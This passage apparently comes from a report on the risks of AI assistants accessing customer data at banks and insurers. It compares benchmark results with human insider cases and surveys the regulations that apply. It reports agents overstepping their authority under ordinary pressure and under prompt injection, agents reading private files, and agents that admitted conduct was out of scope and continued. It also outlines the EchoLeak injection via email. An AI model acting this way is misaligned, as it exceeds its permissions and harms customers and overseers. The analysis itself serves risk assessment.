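Ordinary working conditions caused more overstepping than planted instructions did. The researchers compared 87 pairs of tasks in which the unauthorized action stayed the same and only the pressure changed. Under ordinary pressure, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs. Under prompt injection, they did so in 17.6%. Examples of ordinary pressure include:

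- a vague instruction that leaves the extent of the task unclear
- an old instruction that no longer applies
- an urgent-looking item next to the one the user asked about
- a colleague without authority who presents an extra step as reasonable
- an approved procedure that takes longer than a shortcut

A claims handler's assistant would encounter most of these in a normal week. However, the result is not a reason for insurers to worry less about injection. The study compares how often agents followed injected instructions, but an attacker can choose what to ask for and try again with different wording. The test also used a limited set of injections, all placed in advance.

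The likely consequences had little effect on how often agents overstepped. In 91 other pairs, they did so in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm, such as a financial loss or a privacy breach, and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all the overstepping, so a firm that looks only for losses and complaints would miss many of these cases.

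The test includes 28 finance tasks, which produced 672 runs. The category covers banking, bills, accounting, audits, reimbursements, transaction records, insurance claims and financial approvals. The paper's appendix gives no separate rate for finance or for insurance claims within it. In one relevant failure described elsewhere in the paper, a user asked an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before completing the task.

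Agents asked the user a question before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Across all four models, agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs with such a question, compared with 21.6% of runs without one. Overstepping was less common in runs with a question for every model setting and framework. After adjustment for model, framework, reasoning effort and type of work, the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower in these runs.

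The association between asking and overstepping less does not establish that asking keeps an agent within its authority. The researchers did not assign some runs to ask and others to stay silent, and a model that happens to proceed cautiously may both ask more and overstep less. The adjustment also did not compare runs of the same task with each other, so questions may be more common in tasks where the limit is easier to notice.

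The timing of the questions is another reason for caution. In 313 of the overstepping runs, the agent asked the user at least one question. In 214 of those, every question came after the first unauthorized action, too late to prevent it. Asking "before completing the task" is therefore a much weaker condition than asking "before doing anything unauthorized". In addition, the user was a language model scripted to refuse every proposed action outside the task, whereas a busy handler might approve one.

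Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether the assistant had overstepped in each run, using records of what had changed in the simulated systems. One person checked 100 runs and agreed with 97 of the judgments. The boundary can be unclear, as one disagreement shows. A user had asked the assistant to send a booking agent some performance dates, and it also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The reviewer thought this exceeded the request, but Claude Opus 5.5 treated the extra details as useful context. The same disagreement could easily arise if an adviser's assistant sent a client's accountant a few more figures than the client had mentioned.

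Finally, a single successful run is weak evidence that an agent will reliably complete tasks within its authority, so an insurer can't rely on one clean trial with a sample claim. The researchers repeated 30 tasks three times in each of the 24 combinations. Agents completed the task within their authority in 75.7% of individual runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of the repeated sets.

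### How far the results apply to a bank or insurer

None of these four studies tested an assistant on the systems of a real bank or insurer. The customer records were synthetic, and the databases, mailboxes and other services were simulations or test copies. A real claims system has years of inconsistent notes, tools that limit what they return, and staff who know which files are sensitive. We cannot tell from these studies whether those conditions would raise or lower the rates.

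Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately left unauthorized actions open in their test. A bank would normally block some of them, such as a payment above an employee's limit, so its rate of completed unauthorized payments should be lower than the rate of attempts. But the handler's permissions already cover 12,000 claim files, so a test with open access is a fair approximation of her situation when the assistant reads those files.

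The age of the models is harder to allow for. PrivacyPeek and CI-Work used models that developers have since replaced, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. In PrivacyPeek, GPT-5.1 over-read less than GPT-4.1 and completed more tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 over-read only slightly less than Claude Sonnet 4 and completed fewer. AuthorizationBench used much newer models and still found overstepping in every combination tested, but it measured something other than over-reading, so its results don't show whether newer models over-read less.

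The studies also differ in how much they depend on model-based judges. The reading rates in PrivacyPeek hardly depend on them, since those rates come from matching text. The other three studies depend on them more, because the judges have to decide whether a field was necessary, a disclosure appropriate or an action authorized. The human checks were fairly reassuring but small, and the people doing them sometimes disagreed with each other. In a bank, these decisions would also depend on the bank's own policies, which none of the judges had.

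A firm should therefore not multiply any of these percentages by its number of daily requests. An insurer whose staff make 10,000 requests a day has no basis for expecting 1,920 unauthorized actions, because most of those requests will be easier than tasks built from past failures. To get a usable rate, it would need to sample its own requests, define the minimum scope of each, and run each one several times on a copy of its systems, logging everything the tools return.

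## How does the risk compare with that of a human employee?

An insurer that measured its assistant's over-access would still need a baseline, and the obvious one is the employee who did the work before. None of the four studies above tested people on its tasks, and we know of no other study that has tested staff and assistants on the same tasks. The evidence on people comes from cases that regulators and firms made public after something had gone badly wrong, while the evidence on assistants comes mostly from simulations. We can therefore compare the ways employees and assistants fail, but not how often they do.

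### What staff have done with valid access

In three well-documented cases, employees or contractors misused access that came with their jobs. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Desjardins’ compliance with PIPEDA following a breach of personal information* (2020) examines a theft of personal information at Desjardins, a group of credit unions based in Quebec (PIPEDA is Canada's federal privacy law for businesses). Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the bank Intesa Sanpaolo because an employee had browsed customers' accounts, according to The Star's *Italy data protection agency fines Intesa Sanpaolo $36 million over data breach* (2026). Coinbase (2025), a US cryptocurrency exchange, told investors that an outsider appeared to have paid for customer data. The breach affected nearly 70,000 people, according to The Record's *Nearly 70,000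 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand*.

| | Desjardins | Intesa Sanpaolo | Coinbase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Almost 9.7 million | 3,573 | 69,461 |
| Period | At least 26 months, to May 2019 | 26 months, to April 2024 | From December 2024; the ransom demand came in May 2025 |
| How the firm found out | Police came across evidence in a separate investigation | An internal alert, followed by a review of access logs | Some earlier detections, then an email demanding money |
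| Regulator's response | Recommendations, which Desjardins agreed to implement | A fine of €31.8 million | No penalty known |

The Intesa case is the closest of the three to over-access by an assistant, because the employee seems only to have looked at customer data. He managed agricultural clients for a branch in Barletta, in southern Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), an order that preceded the final decision, records 6,637 look-ups of customers outside his branch, on 460 days. The customers included 34 national politicians, 43 people known from entertainment, sport or the news, and 73 of the bank's own employees and managers. Most of the others lived near him or had some connection with his private or working life. One was his mother, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). He said he had acted out of curiosity, and the bank found no sign that he had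 extracted anything.

His login permitted every look-up. The bank told the regulator that the look-ups could in theory fit his job, since a manager like him may have to query customers of other branches. He defended some of them himself. According to The Record, the regulator later criticized an arrangement that let staff "query the entire customer base" without adequate controls. Logins could therefore permit more than employees were authorized to do before AI assistants existed.

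The bank was slow to recognize how much the employee had done. Its first alert came on 9 October 2023, more than 19 months after his first look-up (PPC Land, 2026), and concerned one customer's card transactions. He continued for another six months. In May 2024 an internal audit counted 3,572 customers he had looked up (3,573 in the final decision), but in July the bank reported to the regulator only the nine he had looked up most often. The regulator learned the larger number from the press in October, after the bank had dismissed him.

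The thief at Desjardins worked in marketing and had no right to read the personal information in the group's banking database. Colleagues who did have that right copied the information, against the rules, to a drive that the whole department could open. He used scripts to gather the files and took them away on USB keys. They included 3.9 million inactive files, some inactive for decades. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites media reports that an investment and insurance adviser allegedly admitted paying $40,000 for lists of members. Desjardins put the cost of the theft at 108 million Canadian dollars, according to Global News.

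Desjardins had applied the usual staff controls. Its security check on the man raised no concerns. He signed the code of conduct every year, along with a confidentiality agreement specific to his duties. New employees received about 23 hours of training, nearly four of them on protecting information. Desjardins described him as a skilled, high-performing employee whom many colleagues relied on.

Criminals bribed some of Coinbase's support agents for customer data that the agents used in their work. The stolen data included photos of passports, bank account numbers, balances and transaction histories. *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the company had already detected improper access by support staff in earlier months and dismissed those involved. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent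 in India. *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (Bloomberg, 2025) also reports the company's estimate that the incident could cost up to $400 million to remedy.

These cases don't show how often staff misuse their access, because an employee who looks up a neighbour once and tells nobody will probably never appear in a published decision.

### Three sources of misuse

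In the human cases, a person chose to look at the data or take it. With an assistant, the same data can come out in three ways:

- the assistant makes an error, such as a query broader than the task
- its user asks for data that he has no business reason to see
- an outsider plants instructions in something the assistant reads

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives similar reasons why an agent may act outside its intended scope: faulty instructions, planted inputs and errors that compound over several steps. It does not list users with bad intentions separately, although banks have the most experience with that risk.

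Most of the failures in the previous section were errors. Their nearest human equivalent is what the thief's colleagues did at Desjardins. The commissioner's report distinguishes employees who don't know a rule, those who knowingly break it without malice, and those who break it for gain, revenge or protest. Its example of the second type is an employee who copies personal information to an open shared folder to work faster. An assistant that requests a whole claim record to write a short letter similarly exposes data to complete an ordinary task.

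When a user misuses their access, the assistant may be working as its developer intended. If the Intesa employee had had an assistant with his own permissions, the bank's systems would have returned the politicians' accounts to it as readily as they did to him, and he could have asked for all 34 in one sentence.

He would also have needed less skill with an assistant. The commissioner's report describes insider breaches as hard to prevent partly because the culprits are technically competent and know where information is. The Desjardins employee had to write scripts, but an assistant with access to the same shared drive could have found the files for a colleague who had no technical skill and didn't know they existed.

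On the other hand, an assistant could make such a user easier to catch. A look-up in a branch system may record only a customer number and a time. A typed request for the accounts of government ministers leaves little doubt about what the user wanted, if the firm keeps the text. An assistant that refused the request would be better still, but none of the four studies measured how often an assistant refuses a user who has permission but no good reason to see the data.

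Planted instructions resemble the bribes at Coinbase because in both cases an outsider without access uses someone else's. A talk at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot serious enough to be listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities. An email from outside could make Copilot use the recipient's access against her, even if she clicked nothing. The talk credits the firm Aim Security with demonstrating the flaw. The demonstration proves that the weakness was real but is not evidence that anyone used it to harm a bank's or insurer's customers.

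The employee is not to blame for this source of misuse, unlike in the Intesa and Coinbase cases. OpenAI advises enterprises to treat whatever an agent retrieves as untrusted, which for an insurer would include much of a claim file.

### People and assistants, point by point

The table shows which side looks safer on seven points, and how good the evidence is.

| Point | Safer side | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
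| Motive | Assistant | Three human cases |
| Speed and volume | Person | Inference from the cases; no direct measurement |
| Unwritten norms | Person | Expert opinion, and simulations with no human group |
| Fear of discipline | Person, by an unknown margin | Individual cases |
| Openness to manipulation | Unclear | Cases and simulations that measure different things |
| One error across many users | Person | Reasoning only |
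| Attribution | Person for who acted; perhaps the assistant for why | Technical standards, a regulator's order and an unsettled court case |

An assistant does not have the financial motives or personal curiosity that can lead an employee to misuse customer data. Money seems to have driven the thefts at Desjardins and Coinbase, and the Intesa employee said that he was curious. The excess reading in the tests had technical causes, such as an asterisk in a query or a search that returned too many passages. This difference may not reassure customers much. Lewis Silkin read the Intesa decision as a warning that a firm cannot play down a breach because someone only viewed the data. The decision concerned a human employee, so it does not settle how a regulator would treat the same reading by an assistant.

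A human employee works more slowly than an assistant, and so does less damage before anyone notices. The Intesa employee averaged about 14 look-ups on each day that he was active, and an assistant could make that many tool calls while answering a single question. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, warn that small errors of reasoning can compound when an agent works at speed and scale, though this is their professional judgment and they give no measurements. People can also cause harm on a large scale without an assistant. At Desjardins, one man with scripts and USB keys exposed the data of millions. With an assistant, more employees could do this, and could more easily do it by accident.

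Ruppert adds that agents may lack not only tacit knowledge of unwritten norms but also the predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, which draws on an international panel of experts, notes that human workers have limits on what they may decide, which data they may use and when they must ask someone senior. Many of those limits are implicit, and managers and workers both use judgment to apply them. An agent needs explicit rules and thresholds, which are hard to get right.

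The simulated office tests support this up to a point, since agents passed on remarks about a colleague's promotion that most employees would have kept to themselves. But nobody asked employees to write the same messages, so the size of the human advantage is unknown. Employees can also know the norms and fail to follow them. At Desjardins, several employees knew about the monthly transfers of personal data to the shared drive, which the group later described as contrary to best practice.

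The threat of punishment gives employees a reason to avoid improper access. The Intesa employee lost his job, and the Garante noted that such access can be a crime under Italian law. An AI assistant faces neither consequence. However, the threat did not stop the employees in these three cases, and we can't count how many others it deterred, because they left no record.

Some evidence also suggests that an agent may state its limits correctly and then exceed them. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test attacked another company. According to Thoughtworks' *Real-world lessons in agentic authority and overreach*, some of them reportedly acknowledged in messages that the conduct was out of scope or harmful, and continued. Some of the safeguards were off or ineffective, and some of the tasks encouraged agents to look for another route, so the incident is a poor guide to how an adviser's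 meeting assistant would behave. It does suggest that a firm should not assume an assistant will follow a policy because it can recite it.

Both employees and AI assistants can be manipulated. The criminals who bribed Coinbase support agents had to find people who would accept, and anyone they approached might have reported them. An attacker who plants text in a document takes less risk and can send the same text to a hundred firms. But an assistant has no money troubles to exploit. The AuthorizationBench tests measured how often AI agents overstep when they encounter planted instructions. There is no comparable figure for people, because Coinbase's disclosures don't establish how many support agents refused bribes.

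A firm's assistants also tend to share a configuration, so they make similar errors. If the assistant in the repair-letter example always searched by customer number instead of claim number, every handler's letters would draw on old claims. If 500 handlers each wrote ten letters a day, 5,000 searches a day would have the same fault. A careless handler, by comparison, affects only her own files. Goss and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how such an error could spread further, in which an agent that checks customers' identities learns a false rule and the agents that look for money laundering then rely on its results. The shared configuration also has an advantage for the firm, because a single correction to the tool can fix the fault for all 500 handlers, which no training course would achieve.

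Attributing an action means establishing who acted and why. With a human employee, who acted is usually clear. At Intesa, nobody doubted whose login had opened the accounts. When an assistant uses an employee's access, the log may show only the employee, even if an error or a planted instruction caused the query. The law is also unclear. The Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026) reports that company lawyers discussed Amazon's lawsuit over a shopping agent from Perplexity, an AI company, and saw it as a sign that the law has not settled whether the user or the agent "accesses" a system. A US appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction in that case in August 2026.

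It is harder to establish why an employee opened an account, because branch employees seldom write down the reason. Intesa told the regulator that it could not determine how many customers the breach had affected without disproportionate effort. It knew every account the employee had opened, but not which of those look-ups were part of his job. An assistant's query can follow directly from a written request, so a firm that stores the two together could check whether the request justified the query.

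Blaming the wrong party could be unfair as well as costly. If a log lists twelve unrelated files as read by a claims handler, she may have opened them out of curiosity, the assistant may have searched badly, or an attacker may have planted instructions in a repair estimate. Only the first would justify a disciplinary hearing.

### Can a firm govern an assistant like an employee?

Some firms already describe AI as staff. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* cites Harvard Business Review research with more than 1,200 managers and executives, 31% of whom said their companies present AI as a teammate or employee. Nearly a quarter said agents appear on the organization chart.

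In September 2026, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton based a governance proposal on this comparison. They start from the controls that large companies have developed over decades for people with authority and discretion. ODSC's *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, which contains the opening of their article, lists these controls: defined responsibilities, technical limits on access to confidential material, layers of supervision, approval for certain actions, monitoring of riskier activities, training, and mandatory escalation of certain conduct.

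For AI agents, the proposal has four main parts:

- Separate what an agent can reach from what it has authority to do.
- Back up written instructions with technical safeguards, such as permissions, approval steps, monitoring and logs.
- Test agents with significant authority periodically, under realistic conditions and under attack.
- Decide in advance what happens when an agent exceeds its authority, from tighter permissions to reconfiguration, suspension or permanent withdrawal.

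Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026) quotes a similar argument from Kate Jones, head of the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which several regulators work together. She compares an AI system to an apprentice who starts with tightly defined tasks and constant checks, becomes a colleague, and later works independently within a set remit. She argues that no firm would hire thousands of people, give them access to customers and data, and only then think about supervision.

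Controls that limit what employees can do also work well for AI assistants. A database restriction blocks a query whether a person or a program sent it. Lawyers in a discussion reported by The Legal 500 would give every agent a defined scope, a named human owner, a list of the systems it may access and a point at which it must stop and refer the matter to a person. An insurer could set these out for its claims assistant much as it writes a job description, and naming an owner would help with the problem of attribution.

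Testing may work better on assistants than on people. An insurer can give an assistant the same tempting task hundreds of times, which it could hardly do with a new claims handler. But the results go out of date sooner, because a vendor can change the model behind an assistant overnight, while a careful handler will probably still be careful a month later. Goss and colleagues note that banks which adopt third-party agents often cannot see what a model update involves. A firm would therefore have to repeat the tests after each update as well as at fixed intervals.

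Controls that rely on a person's character or career prospects work poorly for AI assistants. An assistant has no employment history to screen and no career to lose. Written instructions are the equivalent of training, and in the PrivacyPeek tests they reduced over-access but did not eliminate it. Suspending an assistant protects customers from its next error, as suspending an employee does, but it doesn't deter other assistants. The proposal does call for technical safeguards because written instructions are not enough, so this is an objection more to the comparison with staff than to the controls themselves.

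GRC Report, a trade publication on risk and compliance, rejects the comparison. It argues that an agent built on a vendor's model is third-party software, which a firm should manage as it does other suppliers, by investigating the provider, agreeing terms on data handling and liability, and monitoring the service. It adds that listing an agent on an organization chart only makes it harder to establish who was responsible when something goes wrong. On a related question, 69% of the panel at MIT Sloan Management Review agreed that holding agents accountable requires new management approaches, while 25% disagreed. Some of the dissenters feared that treating AI as exceptional would distract from the accountability of people and organizations.

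The two camps differ less than this suggests. Chandrasekhar and colleagues also argue that a company keeps all its legal obligations when it delegates work to AI, so neither side would let a bank blame its assistant. Each approach also covers something the other neglects. Supplier management deals with the contract and the vendor's updates, while employee-style controls help an insurer decide which claim files the assistant should open at a given time.

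A more serious problem with the employee model is that the standard for employees was too low in the cases above. Intesa let one branch employee query its whole customer base, and Desjardins let a marketing department keep the personal data of millions of people on a shared drive. A firm that governed its assistants as carefully as those firms governed their staff would repeat the same mistakes, with assistants that work faster than employees.

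Of the controls that firms apply to employees, role-based access is the one they should be most reluctant to copy for AI assistants. OpenAI recommends that firms limit an agent's authority to the task at hand and distinguish the responsible user from both the agent and the task. Few employers could set a person's access task by task, but the assistant that writes Mrs Okafor's letter needs only one claim file, and only until the letter is finished.

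## What do financial and insurance regulators require?

Regulators wrote a great deal about AI agents in 2026, but very little of it binds banks or insurers. Most of the binding rules are older. They protect customer data and require firms to supervise their business, whatever technology they use, and regulators can penalize firms that break them. Guidance describes what supervisors consider good practice. Firms may depart from it, although an examiner may well ask why. Supervisors also ask firms questions, which set no standard but are a good sign of what the next examination will cover.

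### Binding rules in the United States

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial firms to protect their customers' records, including against unauthorized access that could substantially harm or inconvenience a customer. Different regulators write the detailed rules that apply this duty to banks, brokers and insurers.

Banks follow enforceable security guidelines from the federal banking agencies. A bank must consider a list of measures and adopt those that suit it. The list includes controls that let only authorized individuals access customer data, and dual control, under which no employee can complete certain actions alone.

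The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-P requires brokers and investment advisers to have written policies to protect customer information. Under amendments from 2024, a firm must normally notify customers within 30 days of learning that someone has probably obtained or used their sensitive information without authorization. It does not have to notify them if it investigates and finds that substantial harm is unlikely. Larger firms have had to comply with the amendments since December 2025.

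Both sets of rules cover an assistant that only looks up data, because they protect the information itself. However, both rely heavily on the word "unauthorized", and neither explains what it means for a program using an employee's valid permissions. For example, if an adviser's assistant opens the wrong client's file, it is unclear whether that access is unauthorized, since the adviser may have been allowed to open the file herself.

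New York's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, comes closer to addressing AI assistants that act with their users' data access. It applies to firms licensed by the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), including insurers and banks. A firm must limit each user's access to what their job requires, monitor authorized users for improper access, and keep audit trails. It must also assess its cybersecurity risks. In October 2024 the department advised firms to include their own and their vendors' use of AI in that assessment, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Updates Financial Services Cybersecurity Regulation to Address AI Risks* (2024).

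Part 500 therefore makes least privilege a legal duty, but it limits access to what a person's job requires, not what each task requires. The claims handler whose login opens 12,000 files could comply because she may need any of them, and an assistant that uses her permissions would start with access to all 12,000.

Elsewhere, state law governs insurers' data security. Many states have adopted a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate. Like the banking guidelines, the model law requires a firm to choose suitable measures from a list that includes access controls and audit trails.

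FINRA's Rule 3110 also requires brokerage firms to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to their business. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral and says generative AI can also raise questions under its rules on recordkeeping, communications and fair dealing. None of this requires a supervisor to approve each query, but a firm whose advisers use an assistant to prepare every client review would still need to explain how it supervises that work.

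### Binding rules in Europe and the UK

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, goes further than the American rules because it limits the use of data by purpose. Article 5 allows a firm to process only personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. The definition of processing includes retrieving and consulting data, so an assistant processes a record by reading it. Article 25 requires a firm's systems to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose.

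This is close to the minimum scope that Zhang and colleagues used in their tests. But the law doesn't list the permitted fields for each task. An insurer could argue that a handler needs some background to write a sensible letter, though it would be harder to argue that she needs all 60 fields of four claims.

The GDPR does not require a human to approve an assistant's queries. Article 22 restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, and a query is not a decision. The regulation also does not require a log of everything an assistant reads. But a firm must be able to demonstrate that it follows the data minimisation principle, which would be difficult without a record of the assistant's tool calls.

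EU banks and insurers have also had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since January 2025. Article 9 requires them to limit access to data and systems to what is needed for legitimate and approved functions and activities. An "activity" could be as broad as handling claims or as narrow as writing one letter, so DORA allows for task-by-task limits but does not clearly require them.

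The EU's AI Act has the most specific rules on approval and records, but they apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include systems intended to assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, with an exception for detecting fraud. In insurance, they include systems for assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health policies. Three articles are particularly relevant to a bank or insurer that uses such a system:

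- Article 12 requires the system to be capable of recording events automatically.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, disregard its output and stop it.
- Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

The EU has postponed these duties for credit and insurance systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

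An assistant that only fetches documents may be exempt from these requirements, even in a lending department. Article 6 exempts a system that performs a narrow procedural task, or only does preparatory work for a person's assessment, if it poses no significant risk. The exemption does not apply when the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects of them. A loan officer could ask the same assistant to find an applicant's payslips, which is probably exempt, and to read her payment history and comment on her reliability, which may not be.

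The UK's version of the GDPR has the same minimisation principle, but the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named executives are responsible for particular areas of a financial firm's business. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those areas, the regulator can act against the executive for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has no rule on which records an AI assistant may read, but because executives can be held personally accountable, they have a reason to check what assistants in their area can access.

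| Binding rule | Access | Human approval | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank security guidelines | Authorized individuals only | Dual control where suitable | Monitoring for attacks and intrusions |
| Regulation S-P | Protection from unauthorized access or use | No specific rule | Written policies, with records of incidents and notices |
| New York's Part 500 | What the user's job requires | No rule on queries | Audit trails and monitoring of authorized users |
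| FINRA Rule 3110 | No specific limit | Supervision suited to the business | Separate recordkeeping rules apply |
| GDPR | What the purpose requires | Limits on fully automated significant decisions | Evidence that the firm complies |
| DORA | What approved functions and activities require | No rule on queries | Detection of unusual activity |
| AI Act, high-risk systems only | Relevant input data, where the firm controls it | Oversight by people who can intervene | Automatic logs |

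### Guidance for banks and brokers

For most of 2026, the main federal guidance on banks' models did not cover AI assistants. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their earlier guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on a model's output. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

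A look-up assistant would have fit the guidance poorly anyway, because the agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a summary of a loan file is not an estimate. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. For tools outside its scope, they expect banks to choose controls through their own risk management. They can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

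The agencies also promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In September, attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the agencies, which had left AI agents out of their guidance that year (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

The OCC, which supervises national banks, filled part of the gap on 4 November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for its examiners. The framework is named after the term the US government now uses for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners to consider how AI changes the risks a bank already manages, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk. The framework's 16 components cover subjects including permitted use, privacy,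 human control and auditability.

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. It says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. By that comparison, an assistant that prepares a summary for a loan officer looks fairly safe.

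Under the OCC's supervisory framework for generative and agentic AI, examiners may consider the scope of a system's permissions and the sensitivity of its data, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The framework has four illustrative risk tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the lowest tier is for uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest is for uses with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances.

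An assistant that searches customers' loan files would not belong in the lowest tier, even if a person checked everything it wrote. A bank that classified it as a drafting tool would be ignoring its access to those files. If that access were read-only, the assistant would probably not belong in the highest tier either.

The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, a lawyers' account of the framework, advises banks to understand which information and systems each assistant can reach, and to consider restricting its permissions. It also recommends human approval for consequential decisions. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that the framework covers whether the people overseeing higher-consequence uses have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A loan officer who sees only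 a finished summary, for example, would lack the information to notice that the assistant had read another applicant's file.

The National Law Review refers to records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, but it is arguable whether reading one extra file is significant enough. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) is more helpful here, noting that examiners may need activity records and a statement of the agent's purpose to assess whether it stayed within its authority. If that statement said only "assist lending staff", almost any query would seem to comply.

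The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Crowell & Moring point out that departing from it is not by itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism of a bank by its examiners. Examiners could still raise concerns about weak controls over an assistant, and the bank's existing legal duties continue to apply.

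For brokers, FINRA's 2026 report is more directly relevant to look-up assistants, because its member firms most commonly use generative AI to summarize documents and extract information from them. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and its handling of data, where to involve a person, and how to track what the agent does. Monitoring may include storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used.

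To detect over-access, a firm would need the record of the assistant's actions, which FINRA mentions separately, as well as its prompts and outputs. An answer often leaves out the extra data the assistant read, as it did in the PrivacyPeek tests. These are suggestions, and Ruppert states in his January 2026 post on agents that the post creates no new requirements and does not relieve firms of existing ones.

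On 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an organization of state financial regulators, released an AI framework for examining state-chartered banks and licensed nonbank firms. Each state can decide whether to use it, according to the National Law Review's *State Regulators Sharpen Focus on AI Risk Management and Supervision*. The framework includes specific guidance on agents and third-party AI, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). Both topics would be relevant to a small bank that bought its assistant from a software vendor.

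The NYDFS has explained how AI affects firms' existing duties under Part 500. Its letters of 21 May covered cybersecurity threats, including those from the most advanced AI models, and its guidance of 10 September covered risk assessments. Neither added obligations, but a New York insurer would be unwise to ignore them. The department's non-binding guidance has often become the benchmark in examinations and enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*.

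The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025. Under the draft, which covers generative AI and agents, firms would keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls in proportion, including human oversight and monitoring. MAS proposed a 12-month transition period after the final guidelines are issued. Firms in Singapore should check for a final text before relying on the draft.

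### Guidance for insurers

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state can issue in its own name. About half the states have done so, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. The bulletin expects insurers to have a written program for AI that makes or supports decisions in regulated insurance practices, including claims. The program should cover human oversight, protecting consumers' non-public information and keeping records.

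The bulletin mainly addresses unfair or inaccurate decisions about consumers. An assistant that gathers evidence for a claims decision clearly supports such a decision. An insurer could argue that finding an address and drafting a routine letter does not, but the same assistant will probably do both kinds of work in a day. It would be simpler to include the assistant in the program than to sort its tasks.

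A newer document, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, gives state examiners optional sets of questions on an insurer's AI use, governance, high-risk models and data. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026. The NAIC's working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at a meeting on 14–17 November. An insurer's answers about AI use should include a read-only assistant, but the questions about high-risk models may not apply to it.

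Version 7.0 is unusually specific about human review. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that examiners should consider whether a reviewer is qualified to judge the tool and has real authority to reverse, modify or escalate a decision. They should also check whether the review process works in practice, using evidence such as how often reviewers override the AI. Examiners also ask for supporting documents so that they don't have to rely on management's description alone.

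These tests suit decisions better than searches, because a claims handler can override a recommended settlement but not a query the assistant has already run. A better test for searches is whether the insurer can reconstruct and explain what the system did. A presentation at the NAIC's August meeting included this among five considerations for judging an AI use, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance*. The others were the importance of the decision, the system's autonomy, how quickly its behaviour can change, and dependence on third parties.

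The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. The opinion, addressed to national supervisors, covers insurance systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, such as a motor claims assistant. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI, with attention to data governance, record-keeping and human oversight, and creates no new requirements. It also calls for proportionate controls, so a supervisor would probably expect lighter controls on a look-up assistant than on a system that rejects claims.

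### What supervisors are asking

In October 2026, the OCC, the Fed and the FDIC were asking banks about many of the controls that their April guidance had left open. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, describes written and verbal inquiries to banks of all sizes. It relies on unnamed sources, and the three agencies declined to comment.

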